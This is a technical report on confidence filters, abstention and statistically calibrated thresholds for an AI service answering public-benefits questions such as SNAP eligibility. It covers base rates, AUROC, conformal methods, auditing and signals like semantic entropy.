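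The reviewers' workload therefore falls much more slowly than the number of wrong answers. At ten minutes a flag, 1,000 questions take 28 hours of review when 100 answers are wrong and 18 hours when 10 are. The review time per wrong answer caught rises from 21 minutes to more than two hours. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.8% for half the flags to be right when 1% of answers are wrong.

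The advisers' own mistakes also matter more when the system makes few errors. If advisers answer 5% of questions wrongly, they make about five errors on the 107 flagged questions. The filter stops eight of the system's ten wrong answers, so claimants receive about seven wrong answers in total instead of ten. If the advisers were wrong 7.5% of the time, the filter would not reduce the total at all. If the system gave 100 wrong answers instead of ten, the same filter and the same 5% adviser error rate would reduce the total from 100 to about 29.

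*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows the effect with real filters, testing how well language models detect invented or garbled references in scientific papers. In the main comparison, 54% of the 1,119 references were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 16% of the valid ones, so 87% of its flags were right. The researchers consider 2% a realistic share of faulty references in submitted papers, and at that share only about 10% of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most reliable flags of the independent tools, but only about 16% of them would be right at the 2% share, and it missed more than half of the faulty references.

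These catch rates may not carry over to benefits answers, which are harder to define as right or wrong than references. But a flag will still be less useful when errors are rarer, because that follows from the arithmetic. Anyone who tests a benefits filter on a set in which half the answers are wrong will therefore overestimate how useful it will be in practice. Vals AI's test of SNAP questions, the best current evidence, makes a failure rate of 10% more plausible than 1% for today's best models. A filter is therefore likely to be most useful now, while errors are more common, and a service should recalculate its value each time it changes the model.

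The filter's two rates may also change as the answering system improves. Kim and colleagues found that most models caught nearly all the crude fake references, such as those with placeholder authors, but did worst on titles that were wrong by a word or two and on real papers listed with another paper's authors. If better answering systems stop making crude mistakes first, the remaining mistakes will be subtle, such as giving last year's maximum benefit of $298 instead of the current $306.

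### The limits of a single score

Researchers often summarise a filter's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Two filters with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold a service needs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are failures. Filter A gives eight of the failures the lowest scores and scatters the other two at random. Filter B scatters all ten at random among the lowest-scoring fifth of the answers. Both have an AUROC of about 0.9. If advisers can take only 20 questions, filter A catches eight failures and filter B catches about one. If the service has to catch all ten, filter B can do so by flagging the 200 lowest-scoring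 answers, while filter A would probably have to flag most of the 1,000.

AUROC also does not reflect how often the system errs, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out. The filter in the previous table could have the same AUROC in all three rows, although the share of flagged answers that are wrong falls from 47% to 7%.

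A common alternative is the area under the error-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it as the error rate among released answers, averaged over every possible level of coverage, so it reflects both the system's accuracy and the filter's ranking. But it depends heavily on the few answers with the highest scores. Among 1,000 answers, a wrong answer with the highest score adds about 7,500 times as much to the total as one with the lowest. Traub and colleagues instead average the share of all questions for which a wrong answer is released. This changed the ranking of the methods they compared on five of six data sets. Their measure is better for comparing methods, but a service will run at one threshold, and its operators need the catch rate and false alarm rate at that threshold.

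None of these measures, in their usual form, accounts for how serious an error is. A filter that misses two false noes worth $900 each has the same released error rate as one that misses two false yeses worth $60 each. Lei and colleagues tried to account for seriousness using 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline, and had language models judge how serious an error on each question would be. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, against 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, against 92% for Gemini. Gemini scored higher, 0.82 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights errors by seriousness.

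That comparison favours cautious models more than a benefits service would, because half of its questions were unanswerable and few services receive so many. The ranking of the models also changed substantially when the researchers greatly raised the penalty for unnecessary refusals. The severity ratings agreed fairly well with human ones (a rank correlation of 0.71), but they covered subjects such as medicine, law and coding, not benefits. A more useful result for a service is that, for three of the four models tested, telling the model to weigh the risk of each question before answering worked less well than simply hinting that it could refuse. A service would do better to set the penalty for each kind of error itself than to leave that judgement to the model.

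### Errors that leave no trace

A filter can separate wrong answers from correct ones only if they differ in a signal it uses. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, any threshold flags the same share of each. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of answers then removes a fifth of the wrong answers and a fifth of the correct ones, so the error rate among the released answers doesn't change.

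*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that, on questions about scientists, a DeepSeek model at its low setting had nearly the same average confidence in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. Individual scores may still differ in ways the averages hide, but a confidence threshold could do little to separate the wrong answers from the correct ones. Other models were usually less confident when wrong, though their confidence often remained high.

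Several signals can also miss the same error. For example, a filter could check the system's confidence, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and whether the answer matches USDA's August 2026 page. The outdated answer that veterans are exempt from SNAP's three-month limit could pass all three checks.

Failures that look exactly like correct answers limit what any threshold can achieve. Suppose 1,000 answers include 100 failures, and 30 of those look exactly like correct answers. A filter with a 10% false alarm rate will flag about three of the 30 by chance. Even if it catches all the other 70, it releases 27 failures among 837 answers, an error rate of 3.2%. A second filter that uses the same signals cannot distinguish those 27 from correct answers. Catching them requires other information, such as a dated record that Congress removed the veterans' exemption in July 2025, or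 an adviser who knows about the change.

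## Setting the threshold and measuring the errors that get through

Whatever signal a filter uses, its operators have to choose the score below which it flags an answer. They also have to measure how many failures still reach users. Both tasks need labelled questions, and using the same ones for both gives a misleading result.

### Choosing on one set and testing on another

The operators start with a random sample of users' questions. They run each question through the system and record the confidence score. Experts who can't see the score then mark each answer right or wrong. The operators split the questions at random into a selection set and a test set. On the selection set, they count how many answers would be released at each possible threshold and how many of those are wrong. They pick the lowest threshold that meets their target error rate, since it releases the most answers. They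 then apply the same threshold to the test set and count again.

Only the second count is a fair estimate for new questions, because the operators chose the threshold for doing well on the selection set, and some of that success was luck. Suppose they compare ten versions of a filter, each on 200 different released answers, and every version has a true released error rate of 2%. There is a 61% chance that at least one version has no more than one failure in its sample, an apparent error rate of 0.5% or less.

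Geifman and El-Yaniv saw a mild form of this with their image network. For five of their six target error rates, the error rate was higher on the test half of the images than on the half used to set the thresholds. The gaps were all under half a percentage point, because each half had about 5,000 images and they adjusted only one number. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports that rule-of-thumb thresholds for language models missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

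More careful rules can have the same problem. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where a published rule for picking the most permissive threshold misses its target, even though the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones.

A test set stays fair only if nobody uses it to make changes. If the operators rewrite the model's instructions because of a poor result, the questions in that test become part of the selection set, and the next test needs new ones.

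### How many answers it takes to show a low error rate

Suppose experts check 300 released answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The operators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

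Even one wrong answer makes the test much longer. To show an error rate below 1% with the same confidence, the operators need 299 answers if none is wrong, 473 if one is, 628 if two are and 773 if three are. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% will probably fail the shortest test, because it has only a 22% chance of giving 300 answers without a wrong one.

Ten failures in 1,000 answers give an observed rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 failures in 10,000 answers, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%, but the experts would need almost 1,700 hours to review them all at ten minutes an answer.

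Only released answers count towards these totals. A filter that released answers to 65% of the 459 scenarios in Public Benefits Bench would leave 298, one too few for the shortest test, and the operators would still need other questions to choose the threshold. The answers must also be reasonably independent, because 300 rewordings of the question about $10,000 in savings would mostly test one rule. A result for the whole country does not establish a 1% limit in any one state. Testing 300 answers for each of the 50 states would require 15,000 answers.

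### Methods with a statistical guarantee

Several methods use this arithmetic to choose the threshold. They differ in which error rate they limit and how firm the limit is.

Geifman and El-Yaniv call their method selection with guaranteed risk. For each threshold it tries, the software calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate among released answers. If the limit is below the target, it tries a more permissive threshold; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the method divides the permitted chance of a mistake among the steps of the search. For the image network, with a 2% target and a 0.1% permitted chance of a mistake, it found a threshold with an upper limit of 1.99%. The error rate on the other half of the images was 1.49%.

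This search can miss a good threshold because a stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate among released answers. If 5 of 100 released answers are wrong and a stricter threshold withholds ten correct ones, the rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. The operators therefore have to check that the final upper limit meets their target.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that avoids this difficulty by limiting the number of wrong answers released as a share of all questions asked. The method requires a measure of loss that never rises as the filter gets stricter, and this share meets that requirement. It picks the most permissive threshold at which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the target, where *n* is the number of labelled questions and *k* is the number of those that lead to a released wrong answer. The 1 added to *k* counts the next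 question as a released wrong answer. With 999 labelled questions and a 2% target, up to 19 released wrong answers are acceptable.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to Google's language model Gemini Pro. The model answered each question once and then ten more times with some randomness. The confidence score was the number of extra answers that matched the first, and the system abstained if the score was below the threshold. The researchers report that the method kept the error rate within the chosen limit on two question sets. When there were few labelled questions, simply choosing the threshold that met the limit on them could let the error rate exceed it on other questions.

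This limit counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, so it can allow a much higher error rate among the answers released. If a service answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, it meets a 2% limit, but 40% of the people who got an answer got a wrong one. The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible labelled sets, while a service has just one. Making it hold with 95% confidence requires a larger safety margin. With 1,000 labelled questions, the simplest formula that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give increases the margin from 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points, although other formulas give a smaller increase.

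*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard theorem behind conformal risk control does not directly cover the error rate among released answers. A fourth method, Learn then Test, covers this rate directly. The table compares what each method limits.

| Method | Error rate it limits | How firm the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Failures among released answers | Holds with a chosen confidence |
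| Conformal risk control | A loss such as released failures among all questions | Holds on average over labelled sets |
| Conformal abstention | Released failures among all questions | On average, or with a chosen confidence at a larger margin |
| Learn then Test | Any measurable error rate, including failures among released answers | Holds with a chosen confidence |

### Learn then Test, step by step

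Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a claim to test. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

1. Before looking at the labels, choose the target error rate *α*, the acceptable chance *δ* that the procedure gets it wrong, and a list of thresholds from strictest to most permissive.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the released answers *n* and the failures *k* among them.
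3. Calculate the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures in *n* answers if the true error rate were exactly *α*. This chance is called the p-value.
4. If the p-value is at most *δ*, accept the threshold and test the next one. Stop at the first threshold that doesn't pass, and use the last one accepted. If none passes, release nothing.

The p-value is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *α*^*j* (1 − *α*)^(*n* − *j*) for *j* from 0 to *k*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers from *n*. In an invented example, a service has 1,000 labelled questions, a 5% target and a *δ* of 10%.

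| Threshold | Released | Failures | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 0.036 | Accept |
| 0.85 | 600 | 22 | 3.7% | 0.075 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 750 | 34 | 4.5% | 0.31 | Stop |
| 0.75 | 850 | 42 | 4.9% | – | Not tested |

The procedure sets the threshold at 0.85, which releases 60% of answers. Using the observed error rates alone would set it at 0.75 and release 85%, since the observed rate there is 4.9%, below the target. But if the true error rate at 0.75 were exactly 5%, about half of all labelled sets would still show a rate of 4.9% or lower. The safety margin reduces coverage by 25 percentage points, and a larger labelled set would recover some of that coverage.

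If *R*(*λ*) is the true released error rate at threshold *λ*, and *λ̂* is the threshold the procedure picks, the guarantee is

P(*R*(*λ̂*) ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

If many services each drew their own labelled set and followed these steps, at most 10% of them would choose a threshold with a true error rate above 5%. Because the procedure tests thresholds in order, it can choose a bad one only if it first accepts the earliest bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most *δ*. The operators can therefore choose and certify a threshold with the same labels, which they cannot do by comparing observed error rates. If they set separate limits for different kinds of error, they have to test each limit.

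No method can certify a target that the system cannot reach. According to Kotte, a system must withhold at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of questions, where *μ* is its error rate without a filter and *α* is the target error rate. A system that fails on 10% of questions must therefore withhold at least 9.1% to reach 1%, even with a perfect ranking. In Kotte's tests of six openly available models, the average error rate was between 33% and 80% on seven of eight data sets. The most powerful of three statistical tests could certify a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, score and strict target. Today's best models make fewer errors on benefits questions, but a 1% target is far stricter than any in that study.

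### When the rules change after the test

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. Formally, the labelled questions and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. This assumption covers the correct answers as well as the questions, so a change in benefit rules breaks it.

Suppose a filter's operators measured a released error rate of 2% in September 2026, just before the maximum SNAP benefit for one person rose from $298 to $306. If 5% of the released answers state an amount that changed, and the model keeps giving the old amounts with the same confidence, all of those answers are now wrong and the released error rate rises to about 7%. The threshold flags no more answers than before because the confidence scores have not changed. The labelled set is also out of date, so if the operators rerun their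 September test, it will count $298 as correct and $306 as an error.

A new law can reverse the answer to an eligibility question, as happened in July 2025 when the veterans' exemption from SNAP's three-month limit ended. News of the change could also prompt more questions about the work rules. If 10% of released answers on work rules are wrong and 2% of other released answers are wrong, an increase in work-rule questions from 5% to 20% of the total raises the overall error rate from 2.4% to 3.6%.

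*Conformal Risk Control* describes a version of its method that corrects for the change in the mix of questions by giving more weight to labelled questions of the kinds that have become more common. This works only if the right answer to each question stays the same. If the right answer for a veteran changes from "yes" to "no", reweighting doesn't correct the old label, so experts have to mark the question again.

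Kotte tested a more drastic shift by setting thresholds on one data set and using them on another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after every answer did not fix those cases, though it worked much better when conditions changed gradually. This adjustment requires quick feedback on whether released answers were right, which a benefits service rarely gets. A claimant may not learn that an answer was wrong until the agency decides her case, and she may never learn.

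Technical changes can also invalidate a test. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model the same but varied how randomly the model chose its words and how coarsely the software rounded the model's internal numbers. They found that tests using the same settings throughout could substantially overstate how well a related conformal method would perform under different ones. A service should therefore repeat its test when it changes such settings, even if its supplier says the model is the same.

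The operators can limit the damage from rule changes by recording which rule each labelled question's answer depends on and the date of that rule. When a rule changes, they can find the affected questions, have experts relabel them, and flag live questions on the subject until the new test is complete. For the yearly uprating, experts can relabel the questions as soon as USDA publishes the new amounts.

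### Training a model to abstain or scoring its answers

A developer can also train the answering model itself to decide when to abstain, instead of putting a filter after it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, which answered short factual questions without access to documents.

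The first approach used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make responses with high rewards more likely. The reward depended on a required confidence level. At 85%, a correct answer scored 0.15 points, a wrong one lost 0.85 and "I don't know" scored zero, so answering raised the expected score only if the model was more than 85% likely to be right. The researchers ran each of four training variants three times.

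For the second approach, the researchers left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy, called a selector, to judge its answers. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. The researchers used another 500 questions to convert its scores into probabilities, and released an answer if its probability was above the required level. They compared the selector with a simpler filter, in which they asked the original model whether its answer was true and converted the resulting score to a probability in the same way.

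On 2,000 new questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selector had an average coverage of 30.9% across required levels of 65% and 85%, compared with 20.2% for the simple filter. Its released error rate averaged 14.5%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. The changes to reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement, and their results varied widely between repeated runs. The variant with the best average results had a coverage of 27.6% and an error rate of 22.1%. Training a model to abstain may still work, since the researchers tried only a small amount of it on one model.

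The selector did much worse when Terven and colleagues applied it, without adjusting its probabilities, to 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. If the probabilities had stayed accurate, fewer than 15% of the answers released at the 85% level would have been wrong. The error rate was 11.3% on TriviaQA but 33.8% on NQ-Open, where the selector released only 4.3% of answers. Under the researchers' scoring rule, the system would have scored better by answering nothing.

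The selector still ranked the NQ-Open answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.85 on TriviaQA, but the threshold no longer gave the same results as on the first set. A benefits service that buys a filter tested on general questions should expect the same problem and set the threshold again on its own questions. Because the selector is separate from the answering model, the operators can do this without retraining that model.

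### Auditing answers in a live service

Once a service is open, experts tend to review only the answers that the filter flags. Their reviews show how many flags are right, but not how many wrong answers the filter releases. Complaints are a poor way to find these errors, because a Californian who is wrongly told "no" and believes it has no reason to complain. The service therefore needs to send experts a random sample of released answers as well.

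Suppose a service handles 10,000 questions a month, releasing 8,400 answers and flagging 1,600. Experts check 160 of the flagged answers at random and find 70 failures, which implies about 700 among all the flagged ones. They also check 420 released answers and find 15 failures, which implies about 300 that got through. The estimated catch rate is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Because 15 is a small number, the number of released failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 170 to 490. Even if the estimate of 700 were exact, the catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 59% to 81%.

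A purely random sample can miss rare topics on which errors do serious harm. If questions from veterans about the three-month limit make up 0.5% of released answers, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. The service can check a larger share of the answers on risky topics, but it must then correct for the oversampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

For example, suppose that 500 of 10,000 released answers concern denials and overpayments. Experts check 300 of these and 300 of the other 9,500.

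| Topic | Released | Checked | Failures found | Error rate | Answers each checked one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denials and overpayments | 500 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 31.7 |

The experts found 36 failures in 600 answers, but this 6% rate overstates the service's error rate because half of the checked answers were about denials and overpayments, which make up only 5% of all answers. Multiplying each failure by the number of answers it represents corrects for this. The result is about 50 failures on denials and overpayments and 190 on everything else, or 240 in 10,000 answers, a rate of 2.4%.

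The extra checks on denials and overpayments make the overall estimate's margin of error about a quarter wider than it would be with 600 answers chosen purely at random, because each failure outside the risky topics now represents nearly 32 answers. The correction also works only if every released answer had some chance of being selected and the service recorded that chance. If the experts never check answers in Spanish, for example, no weighting can recover the error rate for Spanish speakers.

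### When the experts disagree

All these calculations treat the experts' marks as correct. When failures are rare, even a few wrong marks can distort the result. Suppose experts wrongly mark 2% of correct answers as failures and miss 20% of the real failures. If the true error rate is 1%, they will report an error rate of about 2.8%, and most of the failures they report will be correct answers. The operators can adjust for this if they know how often the experts make each kind of mistake. But if they know only that experts wrongly fail between 1% and 3% of correct answers, a reported 2.8% fits any true error rate from zero to about 2.3%. Checking more answers in the same way doesn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing how often the experts wrongly fail correct answers.

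Automatic marking has caused errors of this size in research. Terven and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. They later reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of the 62 marked as errors were correct. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of response, so it does not give the marking error rate for the whole test. The review was also not fully independent, because the reviewer saw the accepted answers and started from labels that ChatGPT had suggested.

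Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had similar trouble with longer answers, which are closer to those of a benefits service. They checked 100 answers by hand and found that one standard measure of word overlap had misjudged 45 of them and another had misjudged 13. They then used a language model to mark the answers instead, and it made four mistakes. They calculated that the error rate it measured could be up to five percentage points too low, so this marking is too imprecise to confirm a 1% target.

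A service can reduce the problem by having two experts mark each answer separately and a third settle disagreements by citing the rule. If that is too expensive, the service can recheck every answer marked as a failure, which removes most of the false marks at little cost. In the example above, it would recheck about 28 answers in every 1,000, of which 20 are correct. This recheck would miss the two real failures in every 1,000 that the first expert passed, so the service should also re-mark some of the answers that passed.

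Experts will still disagree about some answers because the rule is unclear or local offices apply it differently. The service can count these answers separately and calculate the error rate twice, once treating them as correct and once as failures. If 5 of 1,000 released answers are definite failures and experts can't agree on another 10, the observed error rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%. The service then can't claim to have met a 1% target, however many more answers it checks, unless the experts or the agency settle what the rule means.

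## Signals from the answering model: confidence, repeated answers and internal states

The methods for setting a threshold work with any confidence score. The answering model can supply several, including word probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers. Operators who run the model on their own computers can also use the numbers it computes internally.

Most tests of these signals used short questions about trivia, science or medicine, each with one correct answer that rarely changes. The results are a fair guide to benefits questions where the model guesses at a fact it never learned properly, but a much poorer guide to those where it has learned a rule that no longer applies.

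### Token probabilities

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software selects one. A simple confidence score is the geometric mean of the selected tokens' probabilities, (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*) for a reply of *n* tokens. The score needs no extra model calls because the model has already calculated the probabilities.

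Not every supplier provides these probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, a test of ways to make models abstain, could calculate the score for Meta's open model Llama 3 8B but not for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests running the finished answer through a separate open model and using that model's probabilities. This takes little computation, but it measures how predictable the answer is to the second model, which may have learned different rules.

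Averaging can also hide a low probability in the part of the answer that matters. Suppose a reply about the Texas asset limit has 100 tokens, and the model gave 99 of them a probability of 98% each but gave the dollar amount only 30%. The geometric mean is still 96.8%, barely below the 98% it would be if the dollar amount were as probable as the rest. A benefits service would do better to score only the tokens that carry the decision, such as "yes", "no", amounts and dates.

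Conversely, a low probability may reflect the number of ways to word the answer rather than doubt about the rule. "No", "You would not qualify" and "Unfortunately, you are over the limit" mean the same thing to the claimant, but the model divides its probability among them.

Researchers disagree on whether token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than asking the model how confident it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a related measure, the spread of the token probabilities, does this substantially better than stated confidence. Zong and colleagues found the reverse with Llama 3 8B. When they released the 44.7% of answers with the highest token probabilities, 60.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 57.1% when they used stated confidence. Most of the released answers were wrong with either score, so neither would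 make that model fit for a benefits service.

### Confidence in words or numbers

A service can prompt any model for an answer and a confidence percentage, even a model it can reach only through a supplier. The filter then compares the percentage with a threshold.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes early studies in which models' stated confidence seemed to imitate the way people express confidence in the training text. One large study of models such as GPT-4 found them overconfident, and no single way of prompting fixed the problem across models and question sets. Small models are still overconfident. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.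 A filter can't use a threshold to sort these answers because nearly all of them have the same score.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved scores, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

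Several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline of calibrated random guesses, even though they were reasonably accurate. For example, with four options per question, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence scores about 0.19, where lower is better. A model that gets 75% of the questions right but always states 100% confidence scores 0.25, because it states full confidence even in its wrong answers.

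A model's stated confidence can rank answers usefully even when it is poorly calibrated. On a set of questions about obscure facts, Zong and colleagues set a threshold on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence that caught 66% of its wrong answers but also flagged 18% of its correct ones. A service could therefore use stated confidence, provided it sets the threshold on its own labelled questions and doesn't treat the percentage as the probability that an answer is correct.

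### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models a question with their own proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to "A". This method requires one short extra call to the model and access to that probability. The simple filter in Terven and colleagues' trivia test used a similar question.

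In the benefits case, the software might show the model "A Californian with $10,000 in savings is over the SNAP asset limit" and ask if this is true. The check can help if the model is more likely to apply the correct rule when judging a specific claim than when writing an answer. It can't help if the model learned the wrong rule, because the model would judge the claim by that same rule.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this check on four open models from 2024. On a trivia set and a science set, its average AUROC was 0.79 for wrong answers that changed when the model answered again and 0.66 for wrong answers that stayed the same. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the check has some value for both kinds of error, but not enough to be a service's only filter.

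### Repeating the question

A model that has no firm basis for an answer often gives a different one each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking an open model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of its authors, and telling the model to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

A filter can use how often the model's repeated answers to a question agree as a signal, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did with Gemini Pro. More attempts make it easier to detect infrequent disagreement. If the model gives a different answer in 10% of its attempts, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will show no disagreement (0.9¹⁰), but only a 7% chance that 25 attempts will.

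Counting is easy if the answer has to be YES or NO. For ordinary sentences, the software has to recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, does this in four steps:

1. Sample *K* answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. A small language model trained to judge whether one text implies another compares the answers, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
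3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, *p*ₖ, by dividing the number of answers in the group by *K*.
4. Calculate the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. A higher value means that the answers differ more in meaning.

Suppose a Californian asks whether she can get SNAP with $10,000 in the bank. Of ten sampled answers, six say savings don't matter in California, and four say she is over the $3,000 limit. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. A filter with a threshold of, say, 0.3 would flag the answer.

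Now suppose all ten answers say she is over the $3,000 limit. They form a single group, so *p* = 1 and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were correct. The filter would therefore hold back the first reply, even though most of its sampled answers were right, and release the second, which wrongly tells her not to apply.

Operators need to check the entropy scale before they set a threshold. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that the highest possible score is 1. With ten samples, the 6–4 split scores only 0.29, and no question with two possible answers can score above 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore never flag a yes-or-no eligibility question.

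Grouping is also harder with long replies. "You are over the limit" doesn't imply "You are over the limit of $5,000, but Texas ignores part of your car's value", so a strict comparison puts them in separate groups even though both mean the applicant is over the limit. Long replies that differ only in their details can look contradictory, so the filter flags them needlessly.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) avoids some of this by scoring one claim at a time. It takes 25 sampled replies, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy of those three groups. If 15 replies support the claim that Texas has a $5,000 asset limit, five contradict it and five don't mention it, the entropy is 0.95, against a maximum of 1.10. But the entropy is zero whenever all the samples fall in one group, even if all 25 contradict the claim, or if the claim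 is an invented detail in the released answer that none of them mentions. A service using this method would need to check which group the samples fall in as well as how evenly they are spread.

Sampling is expensive because the service pays for every extra reply. Ten samples mean ten more full replies, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 checks. Comparing each reply with only one member of each group takes fewer. The system can generate the replies at the same time, so the user need not wait ten times as long. The service could reduce the cost by sampling only when a wrong answer would do serious harm.

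### Answers that change from day to day

Chatbots that the public uses also change their answers to the same question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff marked the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases". It more often describes chatbots giving outdated figures or presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

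The five chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. The example closest to benefits is the weekly payment to asylum seekers. Several chatbots quoted £8.86, although the payment had changed to £9.95 in June 2025, and Gemini and Claude presented the old amount as current in some of their answers.

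Those answers suggest that an outdated rule doesn't always produce the same mistake. A chatbot that searches the web may find the old amount in one search and the new amount in another, in which case repeated sampling could catch the error. But Full Fact compared answers from different days, and a change between days can also come from a new web page or an update to the model. Its test shows that answers are inconsistent in practice, but it didn't measure how many errors a service would catch by asking the same question ten times in a minute.

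### When the model repeats the same mistake

Tan and colleagues measured how much worse each signal performs when a model repeats the same wrong answer. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. They counted the original answer as a repeated error if all 15 had the same meaning as it, and as a changing error otherwise. They then tested how well each signal separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table averages their AUROC results over the four models and two question sets.

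| Signal | Changing errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on internal states, same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on internal states, other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Of the three signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting changing errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. This is partly true by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for their agreement between samples. Semantic entropy scored slightly below chance on these errors because some correct answers varied between samples, so the filter would flag those first. The other signals' scores are more informative because the definition did not force them to fall, and token probability dropped almost to chance.

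Repeated errors may also make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that changed between repeated answers, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. These models are now old, and the test didn't cover search. Operators still have a reason to measure both kinds of error again when they move to a better model, because a filter that relies on disagreement between answers could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

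These errors also limit how low the error rate among released answers can go. If 5% of the answers with an entropy of zero are wrong, even the strictest entropy threshold releases answers with a 5% error rate. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such a limit when they tested Mistral's Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. They used one set of questions to choose thresholds for strict error targets, but the error rate on new questions stayed well above those targets.

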